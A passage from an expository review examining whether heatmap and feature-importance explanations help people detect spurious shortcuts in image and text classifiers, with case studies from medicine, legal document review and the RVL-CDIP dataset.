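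Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods are ineffective when the cue is unknown, but the last column of the table doesn't support this well. For three of the four methods, the similarity between the two models' heatmaps was only 0.32 to 0.42, which is weak or just above weak on the researchers' own scale. The spurious model's heatmaps therefore looked quite different from the normal model's, even on pictures without the tag, which is a good result by this measure.

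But a difference between heatmaps is useful only if someone can interpret it, and a developer usually has one model and no normal version to compare it with. Two normal models trained from different random starting weights might also produce quite different heatmaps. The published tables don't include that comparison, so readers can't tell how much of the difference comes from the shortcut.

Guided backpropagation scored higher, between 0.64 and 0.75, which fits the conclusion better. But earlier research had found that changing a network's upper layers hardly affects the heatmaps that methods of this type produce. Guided backpropagation may therefore produce similar heatmaps for almost any two networks, whether or not one of them has a shortcut.

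The conclusion has better support elsewhere. A heatmap of an untagged X-ray can't highlight the tag, so a developer would have to infer the shortcut from subtler changes. The paper also includes a study in which participants tried to recognise spurious models.

The similarity scores are also hard to interpret. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, calculated them for heatmaps of random noise, which contain no information about any model. These scored 0.965 for a known cue and 0.996 for both an unknown cue and false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues, by contrast, measured a similarity of less than 0.00023 between two random images. The index probably depends heavily on heatmap scaling, which makes labels such as "weak" and "high" unreliable. Comparing the known-cue and false-alarm scores for the same method and pictures is therefore safer than relying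 on any single value.

### Information that people can't see

Cardozo and colleagues proposed a different test, which replaces the human reader with a second classifier. This classifier receives a heatmap and predicts whether the explained model relies on a planted shortcut. If it does no better than guessing, the heatmaps probably contain no usable information about the shortcut.

They trained 100 spurious and 100 normal models for each cue. Heatmaps from 70 models of each kind served to train the second classifier, and heatmaps from the remaining 30 served to test it. An ideal classifier's average loss, measured in bits, would be

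$$\ell \approx 1 - D_{\text{JS}}(P_{\text{spurious}}, P_{\text{normal}})$$

Here $D_{\text{JS}}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how different the two collections of heatmaps are. It ranges from 0 if they follow the same distribution, which leaves a loss of one bit, as for a coin toss, to 1 if they don't overlap at all, which leaves no loss. Because real classifiers rarely come close to this ideal, the researchers used accuracy as the score instead.

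The pictures came from two collections of simple computer-generated shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes. The planted cues were a small square in a corner, a vertical stripe and noise across the whole picture. These are the results for integrated gradients:

| Pictures and cue | Accuracy on all pictures | Accuracy on pictures of other classes without the cue |
|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 80% | 59% |
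| dSprites, stripe | 83% | 69% |
| dSprites, noise | 72% | 61% |
| 3dshapes, square | 100% | 100% |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| 3dshapes, noise | 98.7% | 98.4% |

The last column is surprising because these pictures contained no cue and didn't belong to the class linked to it. A person could see no obvious sign of a shortcut in the 3dshapes heatmaps, yet the second classifier was almost always right. Learning the shortcut had evidently changed how the models processed other pictures too.

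On dSprites, the heatmaps of spurious and normal models counted as highly similar when the cue was unknown, with a similarity index of about 0.88. But the classifier could still tell them apart with 84% to 90% accuracy on pictures from the affected class that lacked the cue. Heatmaps that look alike to a person can therefore still differ in a systematic way that a program can learn.

Cardozo and colleagues present this as evidence that heatmaps may be effective for unknown cues, but the second classifier had an advantage that developers lack. It learned from 140 models whose status the researchers already knew, and the cue was the same in training and testing. Someone who could produce such examples would already know which cue to look for. The large gap between the two collections also suggests that the results depend on the pictures, and simple shapes are much more uniform than X-rays.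 The findings are compatible with people missing unknown cues, but they count against the claim that the heatmaps contain no trace of them.

### A watermark can attract importance whatever the model has learned

The false-alarm scores suggest that some marks get highlighted whether or not the model relies on them. Clark and colleagues, whose cat-and-dog networks gave a missing watermark only about average importance, designed their experiment to test how much this matters. They used 4,800 pictures of each animal and trained three groups of networks. For the first group, the watermark was on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. For the second, it was on half of each, so it gave no information about the animal. For the third, no training picture had it.

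The table gives each network's AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen dog picture as more dog-like than a randomly chosen cat picture. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Watermark in training | Tested with watermark mostly on dogs | Tested with watermark on half of each | Tested without watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| On half of each | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
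| None | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

Only the first group of networks learned the shortcut. Their AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer indicated the animal, while the second group's AUROC stayed the same.

The researchers then made two copies of every test picture, one with the watermark and one without, and gave both to all the networks. They applied five methods: integrated gradients, a gradient-based version of SHAP, an early method called deconvolution, and two variants of LRP, known as LRP-ε and LRP-αβ. For each heatmap, they compared the average importance of the pixels in the watermark area $W$ with the average over the whole picture:

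$$\text{RIW} = \frac{\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{i \in W} |a_i|}{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} |a_i|}$$

Here $a_i$ is the importance of pixel $i$, and $D$ is the number of pixels in the picture. A value of 2 means that watermark pixels received twice as much importance as the average pixel. If the methods showed what the networks had learned, the value should be much higher for the networks with the shortcut. For cat pictures with the watermark, the averages were:

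| Method | Trained with watermark mostly on dogs | Trained with watermark on half of each | Trained without watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP-ε | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |
| Edge filter | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 |

The watermark stood out in every case, and most for networks that had never seen it during training. Across all three groups, the presence of the watermark in the test picture explained 45% to 67% of the variation in these values ($R^2$). When the researchers compared the first two groups, whether the watermark had been linked to the animal in training explained at most 3%.

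The 3% figure makes the methods look somewhat worse than they are, because it covers pictures with and without the watermark together, and the large difference between the two kinds makes every other influence look small. For watermarked pictures alone, the published averages and standard errors imply that the link to the animal explains roughly 11% of the variation for integrated gradients and 19% for LRP-αβ. The values still overlap too much for a developer to recognise the shortcut from one heatmap.

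High importance in the other two groups may also describe the network correctly. The networks trained without watermarks did slightly worse when watermarks appeared, so the unfamiliar mark affected their outputs. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that networks from the second group may have used the watermark as a suppressor. But for someone searching for shortcuts, all of these highlights are false alarms.

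### Comparison with an edge filter

The last row of the table comes from a simple image filter that involves no trained model. The discrete Laplace filter compares the brightness $x$ of each pixel with that of its four neighbours:

$$L(u,v) = x(u-1,v) + x(u+1,v) + x(u,v-1) + x(u,v+1) - 4\,x(u,v)$$

The filter's output is zero in uniform areas and large at sharp edges. The watermark's text and logo have many sharp edges, so the filter highlights them about as strongly as the importance methods do. Since the filter's output doesn't depend on the network, a heatmap that resembles it is weak evidence that the network uses the watermark.

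Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with inverted pixel values (1 for black, 0 for white) to separate the effect of edges from that of brightness. The pictures contained the same information, and the networks were about as accurate as before. The magnitude of the filter's output also stayed the same. But Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now gave the bright watermark less importance than the same area without a watermark, and integrated gradients did so for the first two groups of networks. The results from deconvolution and LRP-αβ didn't reverse.

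For integrated gradients, the reversal follows largely from the formula. With the software's default baseline of zeros, each pixel's score is its value multiplied by an average gradient. If two pixels both have an average gradient of 0.1, a bright pixel with a value of 0.9 scores 0.09 and a dark one with a value of 0.2 scores 0.02. Inversion changes their values to 0.1 and 0.8, so with gradients of the same size, the originally dark pixel gets the larger score. The baseline is still all zeros, but zeros now represent a white picture instead of a black one, so another baseline might have produced a different result.

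Clark and colleagues deliberately kept the default settings. A developer looking for an unknown shortcut can't tune a method until it highlights the right area, because they don't know which area that is. This is a good reason to test the defaults, which many people use, but the results don't show how well a carefully chosen baseline would work.

Taking absolute values may also have hidden a difference between the networks. Suppose two watermark pixels score +3 and −3 in one network and +3 and +3 in another. Both networks have an average absolute score of 3, although the watermark has no overall effect on the first network's output and a large effect on the second's. In networks with the shortcut, the watermark should mostly count towards "dog", while in the others the positive and negative scores might partly cancel. Clark and colleagues ignored the signs because they wanted to measure general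 importance rather than support for one animal, so their figures apply to heatmaps that show only the strength of each score.

A second experiment gave similar results for a cue that covers the whole picture. The researchers darkened half of 15,000 animal pictures and brightened half of 15,000 vehicle pictures. Networks trained on these pictures relied on lightness, and their AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when lightness no longer indicated the class. Four of the five methods gave lightness more importance in bright pictures and less in dark ones, whether or not the network had learned the shortcut. The fifth, deconvolution, gave lightness more importance in both the darkened and the brightened pictures, but only for networks that had learned the shortcut.

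### What remains of the watermark discovery

Clark and colleagues argue that the horse photographs may have made LRP look better than it is. The watermark was both a shortcut and conspicuous, so a method that responds mainly to conspicuous marks would also have highlighted it. The heatmap alone can't show whether LRP highlighted the watermark because the model relied on it or because it stood out.

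But Lapuschkin and colleagues didn't rely on the heatmap alone. When they added the tag to the Ferrari picture, the Fisher vector classifier's answer changed, which is direct evidence of a shortcut regardless of what the heatmap was responding to. The two models' heatmaps also differed, with one highlighting the tag and the other the horse and rider. In the aeroplane pictures, the program found a shortcut based on plain blue padding, which an edge filter would hardly highlight. These observations don't fit the view that heatmaps depend almost entirely on the picture.

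The two studies also used different models. The 2019 watermark shortcut was in a Fisher vector classifier, while Clark and colleagues tested one standard type of convolutional neural network. Their LRP-αβ settings match those the 2019 study used for a neural network trained on a different set of photographs. Their experiment therefore raises a serious alternative explanation for the original heatmap but does not show that it is correct.

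Comparing models is one way to separate the effect of the picture from that of training. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019) describes a test in which researchers vary how often an object appears in the training data, so that it matters more to one model than to another. A good attribution method should then give the object more importance in the first model. Some tested methods gave higher scores to the less important features, which would lead a developer to investigate the wrong cue.

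Few developers have a second model for which they know the right answer. With only one heatmap, they can still do as Lapuschkin and colleagues did and use it to choose which part of the picture to edit. But they would have to check many conspicuous marks that turn out to be harmless, and would probably never think to check for a slight blur.

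## Do people notice the error when they see the explanation?

A heatmap that highlights a spurious cue exposes the error only if the viewer realises that the model shouldn't rely on that cue. Two experiments showed people explanations of a model that relied on a spurious cue and asked whether they would trust the model. Most participants recognised the problem in the 2016 experiment, but the typical participant in the 2022 experiment ended up undecided.

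### Wolves in the snow

In the paper that introduced LIME, *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin trained a classifier on only 20 photographs to distinguish wolves from huskies. They chose the photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light area at the bottom of the picture, regardless of what the animal looked like.

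The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. They first saw ten predictions without explanations. Eight were correct. In the other two, the classifier labeled a husky on snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The researchers asked the students whether they trusted the algorithm to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it distinguished wolves from huskies. The students then saw the same pictures with LIME's highlights and answered the same questions again. Three independent evaluators judged from the answers whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

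| | Before seeing highlights | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The highlights seem to have helped a good deal, but most of the students already distrusted the classifier before they saw them, and nearly half had already included snow among their guesses. The experiment also had no comparison group that looked at the pictures twice without highlights. A second look alone might have drawn some students' attention to the background.

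*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a later version with such comparisons, using similar photographs. Participants predicted the classifier's answers. Some trained with explanations and some without, while a third group saw maps that mark whatever stands out in a picture, regardless of the classifier. These uninformative maps made people worse at this task. The heatmaps that resembled the output of an edge filter might therefore also be worse for a reader than no heatmap.

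Ribeiro and colleagues also found that explanations helped people compare text classifiers. They used newsgroup posts about Christianity and atheism, in which message headers and authors' names give away the group. A classifier trained on the original posts correctly classified 94.0% of posts set aside for testing, but only 57.3% of web pages about the same subjects. A version trained without many of these features scored 88.6% on the test posts and 69.0% on the web pages. Crowd workers who compared the words highlighted for each classifier were good at picking the one that did better on the web pages, although it had scored lower on the test posts.

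In another experiment, crowd workers deleted highlighted words that seemed unrelated to the subject. After three rounds, about 11 minutes of work in total, the retrained classifiers did much better on the web pages. Both tasks are well suited to highlights because a word like "posting" clearly has nothing to do with religion. Comparing two classifiers is also easier than judging one alone.

### A study in which half the participants had no warning

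Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants looked at a dog-breed classifier's predictions and rated how likely they were to recommend it, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told a randomly chosen half of the participants about possible spurious signals.

Some participants saw only the predictions, and others also saw one of three types of explanation: a SmoothGrad heatmap, a ranking of the training pictures by their influence on the prediction, or a TCAV score. TCAV measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept, such as a hospital tag, that someone has defined with example pictures. The table gives the median ratings.

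| Participants saw | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| SmoothGrad highlights | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, every type of explanation lowered the median rating of the shortcut model from 4 to 3. That is the middle of the scale, so the typical participant had doubts about the model without rejecting it. Only people given both a warning and concept scores had a median below the middle, at 2. People given a warning and highlights had a median of 3, and their ratings did not differ reliably from those of people given a warning but no explanation.

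Participants who saw highlights without a warning gave the normal model a median rating of 4 and the shortcut model a 3, whereas those who saw only predictions gave both a 4. The highlights therefore seem to have helped people tell the models apart, a modest benefit that Adebayo and colleagues understate when they call all the methods ineffective without a warning. However, a small change in the answers can shift a median by one point. People who saw the influential training pictures gave both models a 3, so the pictures didn't help them tell the models apart.

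Concept scores may have produced the better result because someone has to choose the concepts before the method can test them, so a display that includes "tag" already labels the feature that may be spurious. With a heatmap, the reader has to work out what the highlighted pixels have in common.

### Why the two results differ

Snow is easy to see and name, and everyone knows it isn't part of a wolf. LIME also highlights whole patches of a picture, which are easier to recognise as snow than the scattered pixels of a SmoothGrad heatmap.

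The students in the wolf experiment were also somewhat prepared. They knew enough about machine learning to expect spurious correlations, and the researchers asked them directly how the algorithm worked. In the dog-breed study, about a quarter of the participants were unfamiliar with machine learning. But preparation can't explain the whole difference, because the warning did not lower the median rating of the shortcut model among people who saw highlights.

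The choice of examples probably mattered too. Ribeiro and colleagues showed both kinds of mistake among ten predictions, and both mistakes fitted the snow rule. A reviewer who draws ten emails at random from the constructed dataset has about a 35% chance of seeing no mistakes. The chance of seeing both kinds, a privileged email without a footer and an ordinary email with one, is about 15%.

The studies also measured different things. The 2016 study counted the students who trusted the classifier, while the 2022 study reported a median rating on a five-point scale. Someone who would answer "no" to a yes-or-no question about trust might still choose 3 on the scale.

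### Highlights that puzzle the reader

Readers can also reject a good feature because it looks odd. *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* (Qu, Arguello and Wang, 2024) examines this with classifiers trained on Amazon reviews. In these reviews, "problems" predicts a positive opinion because satisfied customers write phrases like "without any problems". In reviews of car products, "fit" predicts a negative opinion because people mostly mention the fit when it is wrong. These words are valid evidence, and the study included only words whose removal made the classifier significantly worse.

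Each of the 300 participants judged whether each of four puzzling words predicted a positive or a negative review, and whether an AI system should treat it as strong evidence. Without further help, they got the first answer right 50% of the time and both answers right 25% of the time, no better than guessing.

The 50% is unsurprising, because the researchers had chosen words that mislead intuition and did not show this group which way the classifier used them. Many importance displays do show the direction. The 25% is more worrying, because even when participants had the direction right, they rejected the word as evidence about half the time, and a developer who did the same would remove a useful feature.

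Other groups had tools to help them. Participants gave better answers when they saw a pie chart of the positive and negative reviews containing the word, as expected, since the chart shows the correct direction. But those with only the chart struggled to think of situations in which someone would use the word that way, and they did not find the system more understandable or trustworthy than the group without tools did. The best results came from combining the chart with example reviews or typical phrases.

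The chart alone could mislead readers when the model relies on a shortcut. In the email example, it would show that 90% of emails with the footer are privileged, which makes the footer look like good evidence. Example emails would be more useful, because a reader who finds the footer under a lunch invitation can guess that a program adds it.

When people can't explain a highlight, they may invent a reason. Qu and colleagues cite an experiment by Schuff and colleagues, who highlighted random words in reviews and presented them as important. Participants made up explanations for why these words mattered.

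A strange word can also reflect a real pattern and still be an unreliable cue. Qu, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?*, trained a classifier to detect fake reviews of Chicago hotels, and "Chicago" was one of the words that predicted a fake. This is probably because people who invent a review tend to use the hotel's full name, including the city. "Chicago" would be of little use for detecting fake reviews of Houston hotels, which would mention Houston instead.

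The researchers gave 30 such words to large language models and asked for patterns that might explain them. A plausible explanation can be wrong, so they tested the patterns by giving them back to the models as hints for detecting fake reviews. Accuracy rose by two to five percentage points. A simple classifier based on the patterns also did better on hotels in three other cities than one based on the words. People understood the words better when they were shown the patterns.

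### How a few highlights become a rule

People usually look at highlighted examples to learn how the model works in general, but a few examples can easily mislead them. In *EXSUM*, Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022) measured how far such generalisations hold for a language model that classifies film reviews.

In one positive review, "memorable" had a SHAP score of 0.48, the highest of any word, while "for" scored −0.02. A reader might conclude that the model gives high scores to strongly positive words and ignores function words such as "for". To test the conclusion about positive words, the researchers turned it into a precise rule: any word more positive than "memorable" should score between 0.48 and 1. They then calculated the rule's validity:

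$$\text{validity} = P\big(\text{score is in the predicted range} \mid \text{the rule applies to the word}\big)$$

The rule was right for only 3.1% of the words it covered. To be right about 90% of the time, it would have to allow any score from −0.01 to 1. That range is nearly useless for describing positive words, because about 71% of all words in the reviews fall within it.

The rule that function words score between −0.05 and 0.05 did better, but it held for only 64% of them. The test of positive words is somewhat strict, because someone who says that positive words get high scores may not mean at least 0.48. But even the loosest version, that positive words never count against a positive rating by more than a trace, fails about one time in ten.

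The same mistake can hide a shortcut. Suppose the footer's score is spread over ten words, so that "advice" is the most strongly highlighted word in an email. A reviewer who sees three such emails may conclude that the model detects requests for legal advice, although its decision depends only on whether the footer is present.

### From the model to the world

Researchers make a related mistake when they treat an explanation of a model as a finding about the world. Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, reviewed 150 business research papers from 2018 to 2024 that used SHAP or LIME to explain a model. In 42% of them, the authors used the explanations to draw conclusions about the data. Another 15% had ambiguous wording. Leading journals had published 76% of the papers in the 42% group.

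Typical claims were that a factor has a positive effect on the outcome, that one factor matters more than another, or that certain factors matter most. One paper used SHAP scores to say which smartphone features customers prefer. The review classified how authors worded their conclusions but did not check whether the conclusions were false, so some may well be true.

Ragodos and colleagues simulated loan applications with a known approval rule. They trained a neural network that predicted the decisions with 86% accuracy, then used SHAP to explain its prediction for an invented applicant called John. Late payments received the highest score, which was positive, although they lower the chance of approval under the rule.

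The formula for SHAP values in a linear model, $\phi_i = w_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, explains the sign. The rule's weight for late payments is −0.75, measured in standard deviations. John has no late payments, which is about 1.7 standard deviations below average, so a model that had learned the rule exactly would give a score of

$$(-0.75) \times (-1.7) \approx +1.3$$

The correct reading of the score is that John's clean record helps him. A reader who thinks it means that late payments help applicants has the relationship backwards.

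SHAP also gave John's being married a negative score, although being married slightly improves the chance of approval under the true rule. His deviation from the average can't explain this, because he is above average on a feature with a positive weight. Either the network had learned something different from the true rule, or SHAP described the network inaccurately. Ragodos and colleagues recommend using such scores only to suggest hypotheses, which researchers should then test by other means.

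### Do highlights make people accept wrong predictions?

An explanation may also persuade people to follow a model when it is wrong. Measuring this requires comparing people who see highlights with people who see the same prediction without them, because a prediction alone can be very persuasive. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

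Studies of doctors have found little benefit from adding highlights to AI advice. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes one study of 35 neurosurgeons. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with its predictions, and 88.5% with predictions and SmoothGrad heatmaps. When the explanations led surgeons to change their decisions, 31% of the changes were incorrect. In other studies it reviews, doctors rated heatmaps as understandable and trustworthy, but those ratings don't measure whether the heatmaps improved their decisions.

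*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes a larger study in which 457 clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure. Advice from a biased AI, shown with explanations, lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias. This drop combines the effects of the advice and the explanations, so it doesn't show that the explanations themselves did harm.

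Weaker evidence comes from *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, in which ten clinicians followed the AI's predictions 86% of the time on average, including some that were wrong. More experienced clinicians followed them more often, the opposite of what one might expect from the mammogram study. However, the sample was very small, and the cases the AI got wrong also seemed harder for people.

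Some studies have found a benefit. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes an experiment that gave clinicians both correct and incorrect recommendations. With explanations, clinicians did better overall at accepting the correct ones and rejecting the incorrect ones. In 11 of the 57 studies, clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence, although three of these also found signs of bias or overreliance.

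The studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) notes that earlier studies of whether correct explanations help people mostly measured trust, or how accurate people and AI were together. Neither measure shows whether people understood the model. For example, a doctor can reject a model's wrong diagnosis because the patient's symptoms don't fit, without noticing that the model relied on a hospital tag.

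Written explanations can increase reliance too. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people who saw only an AI's predictions followed the correct ones more often than the wrong ones. Adding explanations written by a language model increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on correct ones, and average accuracy did not improve.

Even accurate information can have this effect if it leaves out the cue. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicted that Black men would fail the American bar exam and everyone else would pass. It was right 93.7% of the time, slightly less often than if it had predicted that everyone would pass (94.8%). The 83 participants, recruited online, each judged eight candidates while seeing the model's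 predictions.

All participants saw the candidate's profile. Some also saw accuracy figures, and the group with the most detail also saw charts of the candidate's features and similar candidates. All of this information was correct. People in the most detailed group followed wrong predictions 89.3% of the time, compared with 75.3% for the others. Of the 28 people with the least information, 12 noticed a problem with race or gender, a larger share than in either of the other groups. Nobody fully worked out how the model made its predictions.

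This experiment tested the effect of extra detail, not highlights. Correll and colleagues left out importance scores because these would have revealed that the model used only race and gender. Unlike the email footer, race and gender are features many people would immediately recognise as a bad basis for predicting an exam result.

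## What has happened with legal documents?

Lawyers preparing documents for a lawsuit may also have to judge a model's decision from a short highlighted passage. If they accept a bad reason for the decision, they may send the opposing side a confidential email or withhold a document it is entitled to see.

### How a classifier sorts the files

In document review, lawyers look for responsive documents, those that fall within the scope of the other side's request, and decide which of them are privileged. The UCSF Industry Documents Library's *Privileged and Confidential Documents* lists three kinds of privileged material: communications between lawyer and client, work prepared for litigation, and exchanges between parties with a joint defence or common legal interest. A document isn't privileged just because it is confidential. For example, companies often hand over trade secrets under a court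 order that forbids the other side to disclose them.

Companies regularly spend millions of dollars reviewing documents, so many law firms use text classifiers, a practice they call predictive coding or technology-assisted review. Lawyers label a sample of the documents, and a program uses these labels to train a classifier, often a logistic regression on word frequencies. The classifier then scores every remaining document, and the team chooses a cut-off, often one that finds about 75% of the responsive documents.

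Each label applies to a whole document. A lawyer may label a long report as responsive because of one sentence, but the classifier learns from all the words in the report, including those in letterheads, signatures and footers.

### Finding the passage behind a prediction

Since a single passage can make a document responsive, researchers have tried to explain predictions by showing lawyers the passage that matters most. *Explainable Text Classification in Legal Document Review* (Chhatwal, Keeling and colleagues, 2019) used 688,294 documents from a real case. Lawyers had found 41,739 of them responsive and had highlighted a reason in each, in passages averaging 52 words. The experiments used 23,791 responsive documents whose highlights were neither very short nor very long.

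A program divided each document into 50-word windows, with a new window starting every 25 words. The classifier scored each window as if it were a separate document. In 44% of the documents, the highest-scoring window overlapped the lawyer's highlight. A document of average length has 39 windows, and a 52-word highlight overlaps about four of them, so a randomly chosen window would overlap the highlight about 10% of the time, and more often in shorter documents.

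Mahoney, Gronvall and colleagues (2019), in *A Framework for Explainable Text Classification in Legal Document Review*, used the same documents but required the window and the highlight to overlap by roughly half. They compared three scores for a window $s$ in a document $d$. The first is again the classifier's output for the window alone, $f(s)$. The second is a form of occlusion, the relative fall in the document's score when the window is removed:

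$$\frac{f(d) - f(d_{\setminus s})}{f(d)}$$

If removing the window raises the score, this counts as zero. The third score uses the classifier's 100 highest-weighted words. With $w_t$ for the weight of word $t$ and $x_t$ for its value in the document, the window's share of the total is

$$\frac{\sum_{t \in s} w_t x_t}{\sum_{t \in d} w_t x_t}$$

The table shows how often the chosen windows matched the lawyer's highlight, for responsive documents above the cut-off.

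| Method | Best 50-word window | Any of the best five 50-word windows | Best 200-word window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window alone | 33.5% | 67.2% | 53.8% |
| Fall in score after removal | 33.2% | 62.7% | 54.2% |
| Highest-weighted words | 16.3% | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| Weighted combination | 34.0% | 67.5% | 54.4% |

Mahoney and colleagues concluded from the 34% that lawyers would need to read only the 50-word passages for at least a third of the documents under review. This is too optimistic, because the figure covers only documents that were actually responsive. Lawyers would also have to review documents that the classifier had wrongly flagged, which contain no responsive passage. And nobody knows in advance which documents have a good passage, so lawyers would have to read the rest of each document unless its passage clearly answered the request.

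The remaining two-thirds are also hard to interpret. A document can contain several responsive passages, so the classifier may have found one that the lawyer didn't highlight. The scoring method may also have picked the wrong passage, or the classifier may have relied on a shortcut. The study doesn't report how often each happened.

The method can find documents that the classifier missed. A classifier was used to find messages about protecting manatees among emails to and from Jeb Bush when he was governor of Florida. It gave one long email thread a score of 34.8 out of 100, below the cut-off of 50. But a passage near the start, which objected to a speedboat race in manatee habitat, scored 87 on its own, while the rest of the thread scored only 2.9. The discussion had moved on to administrative matters, and those words had lowered the overall score.

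### What happens if the passage is a shortcut?

Scoring whole passages can make a footer more conspicuous than highlighting individual words, which can divide the footer's importance among many words. The classifiers in both studies used normalised word frequencies, so the score depends roughly on each word's share of the text. A 40-word footer makes up about 4% of a 970-word email but 80% of a 50-word window. If the footer's words have large weights, the window containing the footer will probably score highest.

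A lawyer who reads only this window sees little besides the footer, and could easily confirm a wrong prediction if the footer contains a word like "privileged". If the team then retrained the classifier on these confirmations, the new labels would strengthen the shortcut. Reading the whole email would reveal the mistake, but the proposal saves time by letting lawyers skip the rest of it.

The opposite mistake, clearing a privileged email for release when it has no footer, would be even harder to notice, because these methods normally produce passages only for documents that the classifier has flagged. Searching unflagged emails for high-scoring passages, as in the manatee example, would help only if the classifier had also learned to recognise legal advice.

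Unlike labels for whole documents, the lawyers' highlights indicate valid reasons for a label. Chhatwal and colleagues used them to train a second classifier to distinguish highlighted passages from random passages in non-responsive documents. If lawyers don't highlight footers, this classifier is unlikely to learn to treat a footer as a sign of responsiveness. In a test, when it found 80% of the highlighted passages, 70% of the passages it selected were correct. When the ordinary classifier found 75% of them, only a little over 25% of its selections were correct.

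The second classifier's advantage was smaller when both classifiers had to find the right passage within a document. Its best 50-word window overlapped the highlight in 48% of documents, compared with 44% for the ordinary classifier. With 200-word windows it did worse, at 45% compared with 60%, perhaps because it was trained on short passages and the irrelevant words around them made its predictions less accurate.

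Highlighting passages takes lawyers a lot of time, so Mahoney, Gronvall and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Text Classification Techniques in Legal Document Review*, tried a method that doesn't need highlights. They trained an ordinary classifier on labelled documents, then trained a second classifier on the passages the first scored highest. They tested this on three legal cases. Because they had no highlights to compare the chosen passages with, they removed the passages and measured how far the ordinary classifier's score for the document fell.

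In the first case, removing the second classifier's passages lowered the average score by 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.47 for the ordinary classifier's passages. In the second case both drops were 0.31, and in the third they were 0.52 and 0.34. The larger drops were partly because the second classifier removed more text. In the first case, for example, it removed 190 words per document instead of 94.

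This test can't distinguish a good reason from a shortcut. If the ordinary classifier relies on a footer, passages containing the footer get high scores and become training examples for the second classifier. The second classifier then learns to select footers, and removing them sharply lowers the ordinary classifier's score, which counts as a success. Mahoney and colleagues mention a related problem, that an inaccurate ordinary classifier selects bad passages to train the second one.

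All three studies looked only at whether documents were responsive, but law firms also use predictive coding to find privileged ones. Some cues for privilege are harder to judge than an automatic footer. A law firm's name is common in legal advice, but it also appears on invoices and invitations. The name of a company's own lawyer is relevant because privilege depends partly on who took part in the conversation, but that lawyer may also write about ordinary business. A reviewer can't tell from a highlighted name whether the classifier has learned when the name indicates privilege.

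A team could instead ask a large language model to decide whether an email is privileged and quote the passage it based that decision on. But models' explanations of their own answers can be incomplete, so the quotation might leave out a footer that influenced the decision.

### Numbers stamped on the pages

Documents from real lawsuits contain strong spurious cues. Researchers often test document classifiers on RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against American tobacco companies, sorted into 16 categories such as letter, memo and invoice. According to the UCSF Industry Documents Library's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a 1998 settlement required the companies to make their documents from the litigation public.

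Most of the pages carry an identification code, often a Bates number, which is a serial number that lawyers stamp on documents in litigation. *Spurious Cues in RVL-CDIP and Tobacco3482 Document Classification* (Larson, Duwal and colleagues, 2025) is a short paper about these codes. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) extends this work as part of a wider audit, and the figures below come from that audit.

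The codes appear on 92% of the pages. They reflect a document's place in the original archive, which is correlated with the label. For example, about 99.9% of the codes on pages labelled "handwritten" begin with the digit 5. A classifier given only information about the codes, such as their position, format and number, assigned 69.2% of the test pages to the right category, compared with 6.25% for random guessing. On Tobacco3482, a smaller collection from the same archive with ten categories, it got 56.5% right, compared with 17.8% by chance.

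These results show how much information the codes contain, but not whether ordinary classifiers use it. To find out, Larson and Leach covered the codes with white pixels, deleted them from the extracted text, and tested the models again. They also retrained some models on pages without codes. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Input | With codes | Codes removed from test pages | Trained and tested without codes |
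|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donut | Image | 95.2% | 84.2% | – |
| DocXClassifier | Image | 94.0% | 93.2% | – |
| VGG-16 | Image | 91.3% | 87.5% | 90.8% |
| LayoutLMv3 | Image, text and layout | 94.8% | 92.7% | 94.4% |
| RoBERTa | Text | 92.5% | 90.7% | 91.6% |
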